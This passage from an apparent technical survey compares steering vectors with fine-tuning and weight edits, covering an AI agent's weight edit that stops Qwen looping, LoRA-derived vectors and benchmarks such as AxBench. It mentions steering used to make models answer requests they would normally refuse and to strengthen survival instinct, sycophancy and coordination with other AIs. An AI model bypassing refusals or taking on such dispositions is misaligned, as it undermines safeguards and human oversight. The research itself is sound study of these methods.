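Critics objected mostly to the word "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the summary suggests Astra just looked at raw numbers, whereas for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also wanted the experiments with code discussed separately from those without. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps: write looping and non-looping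 texts, subtract the activations, and cut down the weights responsible. Wang and colleagues agree that the recipe was standard, but they credit Astra with one good idea, making up short texts, which gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real reasoning did.

Astra found the direction d in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and the strength. Barry showed that an ordinary algorithm could make that choice by posing it as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The program finds a push that moves looping tokens away from d by at least a set amount, hardly affects productive tokens, and involves few neurons. A couple of solves, at about a minute each, produced an edit that changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. It scored 51.7 percent on MATH-500, against 50.9 percent for Astra's edit in the same test. The score was 47.8 percent when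 the direction came from a simple repetition detector instead of Astra's texts.

Because of the rank-one identity, "weight edit" and "steering" describe the same computation, so neither camp is wrong about what the edited Qwen does. They disagree about how Astra found the edit, and here the critics have the better case, since the direction came from activations and the strength was chosen through trial runs of the model. Maier mentions another experiment that supports the critics, in which Astra had to pick out a sycophantic model. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once it could see attention patterns, which are activations, it was right in all three attempts, although guessing would achieve that one time in eight.

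It is still impressive that Astra carried out the whole investigation by itself. Honnibal, one of the sharper critics, thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed every task. It is less clear how reliably Astra can do it, because the researchers made one attempt for each budget of model runs. Maier notes that with a budget of 25 runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 percent.

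Syed found that the unedited Qwen scores 41 percent on MATH-500 if the user turns off its extended reasoning, the mode in which it loops. So most of the edit's improvement from 7.9 percent recovered an ability that users could already get by changing that setting.

### A fine-tune that amounts to a steering vector

Syed also tried stopping the loops by gradient descent, a comparison the original experiment lacked. The training data were Qwen's own correct answers to other math problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the unedited model scored 15.4 percent. Training only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients raised this to about 43 percent, while training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16 percent. With about 140,000 trainable weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random placement worked as well. An edit to a tiny fraction of a model's weights can therefore have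 ample capacity to fix this particular fault.

Almost two thirds of the 1,398 weights were in just four columns, the ones that multiply the nearly constant activations in the first three layers. Changing these weights produces the imitation bias described above. To check this, Syed trained only those four columns, calculated the constant vector that the change should add in each of the three layers, and added these vectors to the unedited model as ordinary steering. On 96 problems, the steered model got 45.8 percent right, compared with 42.7 percent for the model with the edited weights and 11.5 percent for the original. The two edited models behaved similarly but not identically, since the steered model finished 57 of its answers and the weight-edited model finished 69.

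The two weight edits fix the same fault in the same model, but one behaves like a constant steering vector and the other like an input-dependent one. Under the original experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5 percent and Astra's scored 6.7. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit led by 52.1 percent to 45.7. Syed's edit makes Qwen stop early, sometimes too early, so the model finished 88 percent of its answers but got only 52 percent of those right. With Astra's edit, it finished just 68 percent and got 77 percent of those right. Adding Syed's largest edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score at the longer limit to 62.2 percent. Knowing whether an edit's push depends on the input helps much more in predicting its effects than knowing that the edit is stored in the weights.

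### What steering before the MLP misses

Astra changed only the vectors that neurons add to the stream, which steering before the MLP leaves alone. Adila and colleagues show this with a first-order analysis, which keeps only the effects proportional to the size of a small change. In most current models, each neuron compares the stream h with two stored patterns and multiplies the results. If P and Q hold the patterns, W holds the output vectors, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, then

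m = φ(Ph) ⊙ (Qh)

MLP(h) = Wm

Steering before the MLP replaces h with h + Δh. Fine-tuning changes P, Q and W. To first order, the output changes by

steering: WΔm

fine-tuning: WΔm + (ΔW)m

In both cases, writing a for Ph and b for Qh,

Δm = φ′(a) ⊙ b ⊙ Δa + φ(a) ⊙ Δb

Steering gives Δa = PΔh and Δb = QΔh, while fine-tuning gives Δa = (ΔP)h and Δb = (ΔQ)h. The formulas have the same form, except that fine-tuning has the extra term (ΔW)m. Steering before the MLP can change how strongly each neuron fires, while (ΔW)m changes what a neuron adds to the stream when it fires. Astra's edit consists only of this term, which an engineer can supply by steering after the MLP.

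The two edits usually have different effects despite their similar formulas, because (ΔP)h varies with the stream and a fixed steering vector does not. The trained activation edits that Adila and colleagues use depend on the input, so they can approximate (ΔP)h more closely.

### Functions that only one kind of edit can express

Steering and fine-tuning still differ in some ways even when steering depends on the input and is applied after the whole block. Adila and colleagues consider a simplified block that computes x + WF(x), where x is the block's input and F(x) is the vector of neuron activations. Fine-tuning W changes only the WF(x) term. Linear steering multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it changes both terms together.

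For example, suppose every quantity is a single number, W = 1, and F is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Fine-tuning sets a, and steering sets b.

| Block | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x + ReLU(x) | 2 | −1 |
| Fine-tuned: x + a·ReLU(x) | 1 + a | −1 |
| Steered: b(x + ReLU(x)) | 2b | −b |
| Both: b(x + a·ReLU(x)) | b(1 + a) | −b |

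Suppose the engineer wants outputs of 3 and −1. Fine-tuning can produce these with a = 2, but steering can't, because it keeps the first output at −2 times the second. Steering can produce 4 and −2 with b = 2, but fine-tuning can't, because it leaves the second output at −1. Outputs of 2 and −2 require both edits, with b = 2 and a = 0. Adila and colleagues prove a more general result for vectors, that the two edits together can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x), while neither can do so alone.

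The proof is consistent with the earlier point that every weight edit has an exact activation counterpart, because it assumes that the steering software can read only the finished sum. Software that could read F(x) separately could add ΔWF(x) and reproduce the fine-tune. The proof also assumes that fine-tuning changes only one matrix, while a real fine-tune can also change F and the layers before and after. The result therefore covers particular edits at one place in a model, and may not apply to a full fine-tune or to an activation edit that uses more information.

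Because the edits can do different things, Adila and colleagues also tried training a LoRA and an activation edit together. Without a constraint, the two mostly learned changes in the same directions, which defeated the purpose of combining them. When the researchers forced the two edits' outputs to be orthogonal, the pair often matched or beat the better of the two alone.

The first-order formulas hold only for small changes, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. Predictions based on small changes can fail badly for large ones. For example, Hewitt trained one vector to cause a different behavior at each of four strengths.

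### The same trade-off in both kinds of edit

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning of selected weights, LoRA and activation edits into one framework. They treat each as a weight update that a control signal switches on. In the notation used here, an edited layer could compute

(W + sΔW)x + b + sΔb

where s is the control signal and s = 0 gives back the original model. A LoRA supplies ΔW, and a steering vector supplies Δb.

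Xu and colleagues then measure preference and utility for every method. Preference is the model's tendency toward the target concept, such as formality, and utility is its tendency to write coherent text that does the task. They express both in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, and estimate them from matched examples with opposite polarity, such as formal and casual versions of a reply. With every type of edit, stronger control raised preference and lowered utility.

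Xu and colleagues propose that the activations behind good text occupy a limited region of possible activations, which they call a manifold. An edit that moves activations toward the concept within this region raises preference with little loss of utility. Utility falls mainly when the edit pushes activations out of the region. They used this idea to design a steering method that raises preference while losing less utility.

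If the explanation is right, it is another reason to prefer edits such as capping, which stop changing the activations once they are within the intended range. A constant vector written into a bias lacks this advantage because it shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not they are already in that range.

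## How much of a fine-tuned behavior a steering vector can reproduce

Syed's constant vectors stopped a small Qwen model from repeating itself about as well as the trained weights they came from. That was an easy case, because the model could already solve many of the problems once it stopped repeating itself. Other researchers have tested more demanding fine-tunes by deriving constant vectors from the weight change, adding them to the original model, and measuring how much of the new behavior appears.

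How much of a fine-tuned behavior a steering vector can reproduce may depend on whether the training elicited the behavior or taught it. Training elicits a behavior if the original model could already produce it, at least occasionally or with the right prompt, and teaches it if the model lacked the necessary information or skill. If the sycophantic chatbot can correctly calculate 7 × 8 but agrees with a user who says the answer is 54, training it to be frank elicits an answer it could already give. Training it on a drug invented after its original training data ended teaches it new information. A fixed vector is the same for every prompt, so the rest of the network has to produce the right response to each one using abilities it already has.

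### From a LoRA to a vector by differentiation

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, calculate a vector directly from a LoRA. Suppose the LoRA changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and an engineer applies it at strength s, so that the matrix becomes W + sΔW. Setting s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. Let h(x, s) be the stream vector after the edited layer for an input x. For small s,

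h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The last term looks like a steering vector added at strength s, except that the derivative depends on x. To remove this dependence, the researchers average the derivative over M sample inputs:

a = (1/M) Σ ∂h/∂s(xₘ, 0)

The vector a is the fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance from the individual derivatives. With several LoRAs, each has its own strength and vector, and the engineer adds the vectors together.

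The method makes two approximations. It replaces a curve with a straight line, and it replaces many derivatives with their average. For the curve, suppose one number in the stream equals (1 + s)². It rises from 1 to 4 as s goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at zero is 2, so the straight line predicts 3. Taylor's theorem limits this error to half the largest second derivative along the way, times s², which here is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. With several LoRAs, each entry i of the stream has a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian Hᵢ, and the bound becomes

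‖error‖ ≤ ½ ‖s‖² Σ max ‖Hᵢ‖

Averaging the derivative over inputs works well when the derivative is similar across them. Suppose the LoRA is a rank-one update vuᵀ whose output is added directly to the residual stream, so the derivative is (u · x)v. If u · x is 3, 4 and 5 on three inputs, the average is 4v, which is close to the correct value for all three. If u · x is 4 on one input and −4 on another, the average is zero and the steering vector does nothing. Kunda and colleagues show that the average squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two sample inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input.

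Both bounds apply to activations at one layer, so the effect on the model's answers still needs testing. The researchers trained LoRAs for three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, showy language) on conversations that GPT-5.5 had rewritten. They then tried every combination of the styles on three small models and used a classifier to check whether each requested style appeared. Vectors calculated from the plain LoRAs and added at one layer produced the requested style 42.6 percent of the time. This rose to 46.4 percent with HeRD-Merging, which trains small corrective matrices for combinations of styles and scales them to keep the error terms low. The best rival steering method reached 30.3 percent, and CAA reached 27.4 percent. Asked what Channel 5 broadcast in 2002, the steered Qwen model called the channel "that most illustrious of British broadcasting institutions".

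Merging the LoRAs into the weights gave 79.9 percent, but the gap between 46.4 and 79.9 is not a fair measure of what vectors miss. The steering acted at one layer, while the merged weights changed all of them. An appendix to the paper has results for steering at every layer, again with HeRD-Merging:

| Model | Vectors at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
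| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Steering at every layer closed more than half of the gap on Qwen, but a large gap remained on Mistral and Gemma. It was widest for analogies, which these two models used 0.3 percent of the time with steering, compared with 76.0 and 61.5 percent with the merged weights. Fixed vectors can produce analogies, since Qwen used them 66 percent of the time when steered this way. They may still be harder to produce than bullet points, because an analogy has to suit its topic (one training example explained beef stroganoff as an orchestra), whereas a bullet point looks the same in any answer. Another possible cause is that the method calculates each vector for the unedited model, but the vectors at earlier layers have already changed the residual stream by the time it reaches a late layer.

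### LoRAs that act like a constant vector

Some LoRAs do little more than add a constant vector. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this finding to Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 for out-of-context reasoning, in which a narrow fine-tune changes a model's answers to questions quite unlike its training data. The paper extends the finding to more tasks.

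Bozoukov and colleagues studied models that can describe a trained behavior without having been trained to describe it. For example, a model fine-tuned to choose risky gambles answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game in which they had to get a user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring". The researchers trained a rank-one LoRA at a single layer, then tried replacing it with each of two vectors. They took one from the main direction in which the LoRA had moved the activations and trained the other by gradient descent. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

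| Edit | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one LoRA, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Main direction of the LoRA's effect | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The trained vector did at least as well as the rank-one LoRA everywhere, and fell short of the larger LoRA only in the word games. This was a favorable case for a vector, because a rank-one update can only add one direction to a layer's output. The LoRA could still have needed to vary the strength of that direction from input to input, but the results suggest that it didn't. The scores also measure only the models' self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues found separate directions for self-reports and behavior, so a vector that restores the answer "risk" may not restore the risky choices.

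The effects of other LoRAs depend much more on the input. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs to label each token of a summary as faithful to the source document or corrupted. With the labeling layer removed, the adapted models wrote more accurate summaries than the original models did. The outputs of the LoRA's A matrix separated faithful from corrupted tokens with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for a LoRA from ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding vectors built from the B matrix, which sets the directions in which the LoRA changes activations, also affected the accuracy of summaries much more in the model trained to label tokens. A fixed vector taken from such a LoRA would keep the direction of the change but lose the ability to vary it from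 token to token.

### Reinforcement learning in image and video models

Steering vectors have recovered the largest shares of a fine-tune's effect in image and video generators. Many of these generators are also transformers. They turn random noise into an image over many steps, at each step predicting a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. Developers often fine-tune them with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that score well on criteria such as the legibility of words in the picture.

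Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tried to reproduce eight RL-tuned diffusion transformers by adding vectors to the original models' activations. They trained the vectors to match each RL-tuned model's velocity predictions, without using the reward. For the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 188 vectors containing 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA. The vectors differ between layers, between early and late denoising steps, and between image and text tokens, but are the same for every prompt.

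The vectors recovered between 90.0 and 96.3 percent of the improvement in reward on six image models, and 89.8 and 111.9 percent on two video models. The share can exceed 100 percent because the vectors imitate velocities, and an imperfect imitation can happen to score higher. Vectors trained directly with RL, without reference to an RL-tuned model, reached 103.6 percent of the usual gain in human-preference scores and 104.6 percent of the gain in legible text.

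The results depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the vectors. Averaging the differences between the two models' activations, much as CAA does with contrasting prompts, recovered only 21.5 percent of the gain in legible text, while trained vectors recovered 94.4 percent. For pictures with the right objects in the right arrangement, averaging recovered 12.2 percent of the gain and training recovered 95.9 percent. Kunda and colleagues also calculate their vectors as averages, so their poor results on Mistral and Gemma may be due more to that method than to any limit on what fixed vectors can do.

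It may seem odd that one set of vectors can help a model spell a different phrase in every picture. Part of the explanation is in the attention step, where image tokens read from both the text of the prompt and the rest of the image. Suppose an image token with query q gives a share m of its attention to the text. If steering shifts the key of every text token by the same vector δ, the new share m′ satisfies

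m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q · δ / √d)

If m = 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4. When q · δ / √d is 1.39, the odds rise fourfold and the token gives half of its attention to the text. An image token whose query is perpendicular to δ stays at 20 percent. The same shift therefore changes attention to the text by different amounts in different parts of the picture, and that text is whatever the user asked for. In the real model, normalization makes the shift vary somewhat between tokens, but an experiment supports the general account. When image tokens were made to attend to the unsteered model's version of the text, with everything else unchanged, the steered model kept only 20.5 percent of its gain in legible text and the RL-tuned model kept 26.4 percent. Both edits therefore work largely by changing what image tokens receive from the text.

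Some weight changes are harder to imitate. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors to match random weight changes. By the measure used in training, the vectors matched RL's changes about twice as closely as they matched the random ones. They also compared the vectors with a LoRA that had the same number of trained values. After RL, the LoRA had no detectable advantage in most cases, and on one video model it did much worse.

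The LoRA did better than the vectors when the image model had to learn a new face. The researchers used one image generator to invent six people and another to redraw each person in nine more scenes. They then fine-tuned a third model on the ten pictures of each person with DreamBooth, a supervised method. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the fine-tune's gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91 percent. In a similar test with other subjects, the vectors captured the general look of a toy cat but missed the details of its painted face. The LoRA had no more trained parameters than the vectors, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the vectors' weaker results. But the LoRA could change the activations of different tokens in different ways, which may matter more for a particular face than for general picture quality.

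### Language models trained to reason

Steering vectors can reproduce much of what a language model gains from RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and coding. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained one fixed vector in each chosen layer to make the model imitate its RL-trained version. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85 percent of the gain from RL.

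The researchers then trained the same student model to imitate different teachers. The vectors did much worse with teachers not produced by RL, and some runs collapsed as the teacher's outputs became less like the student's. When teacher and student were similar, full fine-tuning, LoRA and fixed vectors performed about equally well. When they differed more, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors, which is also how the methods rank in their ability to respond differently to different inputs.

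Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the end of the network. Gradients there were about as large as in early layers, so a weak training signal wasn't the cause. Cai and colleagues suggest that too few layers remain to turn a constant addition into an effect specific to the prompt. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of trained values without that variation did not bring the same improvement.

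A vector can recover the gain from RL without matching the change that RL made. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors for science questions, one after another, forcing each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5 percent and the eighth still scored 62.0 percent. Two of the sets that Meral and colleagues trained for legible text produced nearly the same gain, although their cosine similarity was only 0.33.

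Adila and colleagues report activation edits that come within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, on average over six benchmarks of reasoning, math and long inputs. They trained at most 0.04 percent as many parameters as the model has. LoRA trained about ten times as many as the edits did, and its results ranged from 2.2 points below full fine-tuning to 0.8 above it, depending on the model. However, their edit depends on the input. It adds W₂W₁h to the activation h, where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers, so its direction and strength can change from token to token, unlike those of a fixed steering vector.

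The researchers also tested fixed vectors and a version with only one number in the middle. The table shows each edit's average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed vectors | Fixed direction, variable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Fixed vectors therefore did well but usually scored below full fine-tuning, and the gap varied greatly by task. On Winogrande, the pronoun task, the fixed vectors in the largest model scored 86.6 percent and full fine-tuning scored 86.4. On ListOps, which tests whether a model can work through long nested lists of operations, the fixed vectors in the Qwen model scored 65.3 percent, compared with 77.1 for full fine-tuning and 74.0 for the edit with eight numbers in the middle.

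Adila and colleagues also trained their input-dependent edit with RL on grade-school math. The edit raised a small reasoning model's accuracy from 10.2 to 84.7 percent, slightly above the 81.5 percent LoRA achieved. Such a large rise from so few trained parameters probably reflects ability the model already had.

### Testing the hypothesis

The RL results fit the hypothesis well. RL rewards good outputs that the model already produces some of the time, so much of its effect is to make them more common. Meral and colleagues looked at prompts on which the original image model had failed from three random starts. From a fourth start, it succeeded 14.9 percent of the time, so it was able to handle these prompts but rarely did. On these prompts, the vectors recovered 97.7 percent of the RL-tuned model's improvement.

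The experiment with invented faces is weaker evidence because it changed both the training method and the novelty of the material. In the benchmarks from Adila and colleagues, fixed vectors also replaced supervised fine-tuning, but mostly on tasks that call for familiar knowledge and reasoning, and they usually lost only a few points. Supervised training therefore doesn't by itself prevent a vector from reproducing a behavior. The experiment with different teachers kept the student and the edit the same, but a teacher's text can have an unfamiliar style without containing new knowledge.

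Whether a behavior is new to the model also doesn't fully predict whether a vector can reproduce it. In the word game, fine-tuning gave the model new information, that the secret word was "ring", yet a vector could supply most of it, presumably because the model already had a concept of a ring for the vector to activate. A new face combines many details that the model has never seen together, and the vectors reproduced it only roughly. Conversely, Mistral can presumably write an analogy when asked, yet the vectors from Kunda and colleagues rarely made it do so, and at one layer the rival methods, including CAA, did worse. This would be a stronger counterexample if fixed vectors trained by gradient descent to produce analogies also failed, but the researchers did not train any.

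More precisely, the hypothesis is that a fixed vector is enough when roughly the same change to the activations suits every prompt and the later layers can already work out the details. A vector could probably replace a fine-tune that makes the sycophantic chatbot state arithmetic it already knows, but not one that teaches it the side effects of fifty new drugs. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model in the same way, one on frank corrections of familiar errors and the other on facts about an invented country, and then training a vector of the same size to imitate each copy.

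## Which kind of edit generalizes across contexts

An engineer who wants a more frank chatbot might build the edit from multiple-choice questions about arithmetic. If the edit works on other arithmetic questions, it generalizes to new inputs of the same kind. If the chatbot also corrects a user who describes a medical treatment incorrectly in open conversation, the edit has transferred to a new format and a new subject. If the chatbot starts insulting users, or contradicting them when they are right, the edit has side effects. An edit that transfers well may also have side effects, because both can occur when an edit acts on inputs unlike its examples.

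Neither kind of edit generalizes better in every respect. Fixed steering vectors often have little effect on some inputs, or shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction, while fine-tuning can change behavior far beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

### From multiple-choice questions to free answers

Panickssery and colleagues ran an early comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat in 2023. For each of seven behaviors, they calculated a CAA vector from a set of multiple-choice questions. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same questions, training it to pick the letter of the answer that showed the behavior. On new multiple-choice questions, most of the fine-tuned models picked the intended letter more than 90 percent of the time. The models then answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed the behavior, with 10 as the highest score.

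| Behavior | Original model | Vector added | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 |

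Fine-tuning raised the score more than the vector did on five of the seven behaviors. It failed on sycophancy, where the model learned to choose the letters of flattering answers but showed no sycophancy in its free-form answers. Panickssery and colleagues say that CAA, by contrast, generalized in all cases, but adding the refusal vector did not change the refusal score. When they tried to reduce each behavior, fine-tuning produced the lower score on four and the vector on three.

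An early version of the results appeared on a forum with the claim that adding a vector beats fine-tuning on the same amount of data. Critics questioned whether the comparison was fair, since the fine-tuned models had trained only on answer letters. Someone who wanted a less sycophantic chatbot could train it on free-form answers or use reinforcement learning. Critics also asked whether adding the vector after fine-tuning could reduce sycophancy further. Defenders answered that each method had already reduced it to almost nothing on the test questions, so finding out would require a harder test.

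Defenders also argued that the two methods learn different things from the same data. Once a model assigns nearly all its probability to the right letter, the gradient is close to zero and fine-tuning learns little more. Subtracting activations still captures any other differences between choosing the frank answer and choosing the flattering one, and some of those differences may matter in free conversation. One commenter suggested that fine-tuning might provide much of the same benefit if it gave more weight to answers to which the model assigned low probability, but nobody in the exchange had tried it.

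The experiment is a reasonable test of how much each method can get out of narrow data, though the critics are right about which fine-tune an engineer would use in practice. Fine-tuning did better on most behaviors, even though the vectors had an advantage. Panickssery and colleagues searched every layer for the best place to add the vectors but did not tune the learning rate, the loss or the number of passes for fine-tuning. They measured the vectors' effect on MMLU in the 13-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show how much each method reduced general ability in the 7-billion-parameter one.

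### The same 500 concepts for every method

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on a much larger scale. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and each edit must make a model include one concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses for the methods that also need examples without the concept. They tested the edits on new instructions, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

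An automated judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score 0, which means an edit can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in broken sentences.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
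|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a low-rank form of ReFT | Activations, depending on the input | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages, as in CAA | Activations, by a fixed vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, by a fixed vector | 0.165 |
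| Vector trained by gradient descent | Activations, by a fixed vector | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is an activation edit in the sense used here. The score for full fine-tuning comes from only 20 concepts on the smaller model, where LoReFT averaged 0.71 and LoRA 0.64. Both the best and the worst edits of a model's internals on AxBench were thus activation edits. LoReFT, the best, was trained and could respond to the input.

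The vector trained by gradient descent came last in AxBench, even though other trained vectors had recovered most of what reinforcement learning added to other models. The successful vectors usually acted at many layers and were trained using a fine-tuned model, while the AxBench vector acted at one layer and was trained on 72 responses. ReFT-r1 did much better under the same limits by training its direction to detect the concept as well as produce it.

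The steering methods did worse despite an advantage in the test. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust. The benchmark is weaker evidence about behaviors such as frankness, because many of its concepts concern particular words. It also doesn't measure whether an edited model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

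Later work on the benchmark narrowed the gap. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a second network that turns a description of the desired behavior into a steering vector. The researchers trained it on up to about 16,000 descriptions from AxBench. On descriptions outside its training data, its best version outperformed every supervised steering method trained on those descriptions. It still performed slightly worse than prompting and the best fine-tuning.

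### Inputs on which a vector fails

According to Braun (2025) in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that even when a steering vector worked on average, it often had almost no effect on particular prompts, or had the opposite of the intended effect. How often this happened depended on the behavior, and steering had no effect on some behaviors. The vectors also worked less well when prompts were worded differently from those used to make them.

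To find out why, Braun applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences behind them pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this with the cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the earlier two-number example, the differences (4, 3) and (2, 5) averaged to v = (3, 4), and their cosine similarities with v are about 0.96 and 0.97. The differences (6, 0) and (0, 8) also average to (3, 4), but their similarities are only 0.6 and 0.8. Both pairs give the same steering vector, but Braun's results suggest that an engineer should trust it less when it comes from the second pair.

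Steering was also more reliable when the vector's direction separated the two kinds of answers. Braun projects the activations for both kinds onto the line through their averages, then calculates a discriminability index, which is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread around them. If the averages are 6 apart and the spread is 2, the index is 3 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 6, the index is 1 and many flattering answers lie closer to the "frank" end than many frank answers do, so moving an activation along the line is a poor way to change the behavior.

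Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared vectors made from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents some behaviors. The evidence comes from two-choice questions and one model from 2023, so it may not apply to open-ended answers from newer models. Still, both measures take almost no extra compute to check before steering, because they use only activations the engineer has already recorded.

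### Letting the strength vary

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) tested edits with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the activation, the same kind of edit that stopped a small Qwen model from repeating itself. The method, CLAS, acts at every layer. It takes the direction from a probe trained to recognize the target concept, and learns how to set the strength by gradient descent on ten examples of the desired output.

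One experiment compared CLAS with fixed vectors, LoRA and a form of ReFT on 11 tasks, including writing in a pompous style, solving math problems step by step and translating English without being told to. Every method could change only one direction per layer. The table shows average accuracy on ten of the tasks. It omits the eleventh, getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, where only the fixed vectors and CLAS succeeded.

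| Model | Fixed vector | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 73.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 84.9% | 77.9% |

CLAS did best on the three larger models, but on the 8-billion-parameter Llama its lead over LoRA was less than one point, with only 50 test prompts per task. All the methods used the same ten examples of finished output, but the two steering methods also learned their directions from up to 200 labeled prompts. Those labels are easy to get, so the comparison may be useful to an engineer with little data, but it doesn't show that steering would do better if every method had the same data. Raising LoRA's rank did not consistently improve its results.

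The benefit of varying the strength depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, fixed vectors scored 86 percent at making text more positive and CLAS scored 87.5, while fixed vectors were slightly better at the pompous style. CLAS did much better on step-by-step math, where it scored 76 percent and fixed vectors scored 42, and on avoiding repetition, where it scored 93.8 and they scored 58.5. A positive tone probably needs about the same adjustment at every word, whereas a math solution needs different adjustments at different points.

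In the Qwen model, varying the strength mattered more than choosing the right direction. CLAS, which varies the strength, averaged 72.4 percent over all 11 tasks with a random direction, while a fixed vector in the direction found by the probe averaged 65.1 percent. In the three Llama models, the fixed vector did better than CLAS with a random direction.

Hsu and colleagues also checked for side effects by steering or training each of the four models toward a single task (math, refusing toxic requests or answering forbidden ones) and then testing it on all 11. Ordinary instruction-following barely declined, but some specialized skills dropped sharply, so a broad benchmark could miss the damage. LoRA and ReFT caused some severe drops that CLAS avoided, although LoRA did about as well as CLAS when the target was math. Hsu and colleagues did not adjust the methods to cause equal damage before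 comparing their accuracy on the target task, and neither did the Llama 2 comparison or AxBench. A method that looks better in these tests may therefore only strike a different balance between the target behavior and the model's other abilities.

### Narrow training with broad effects

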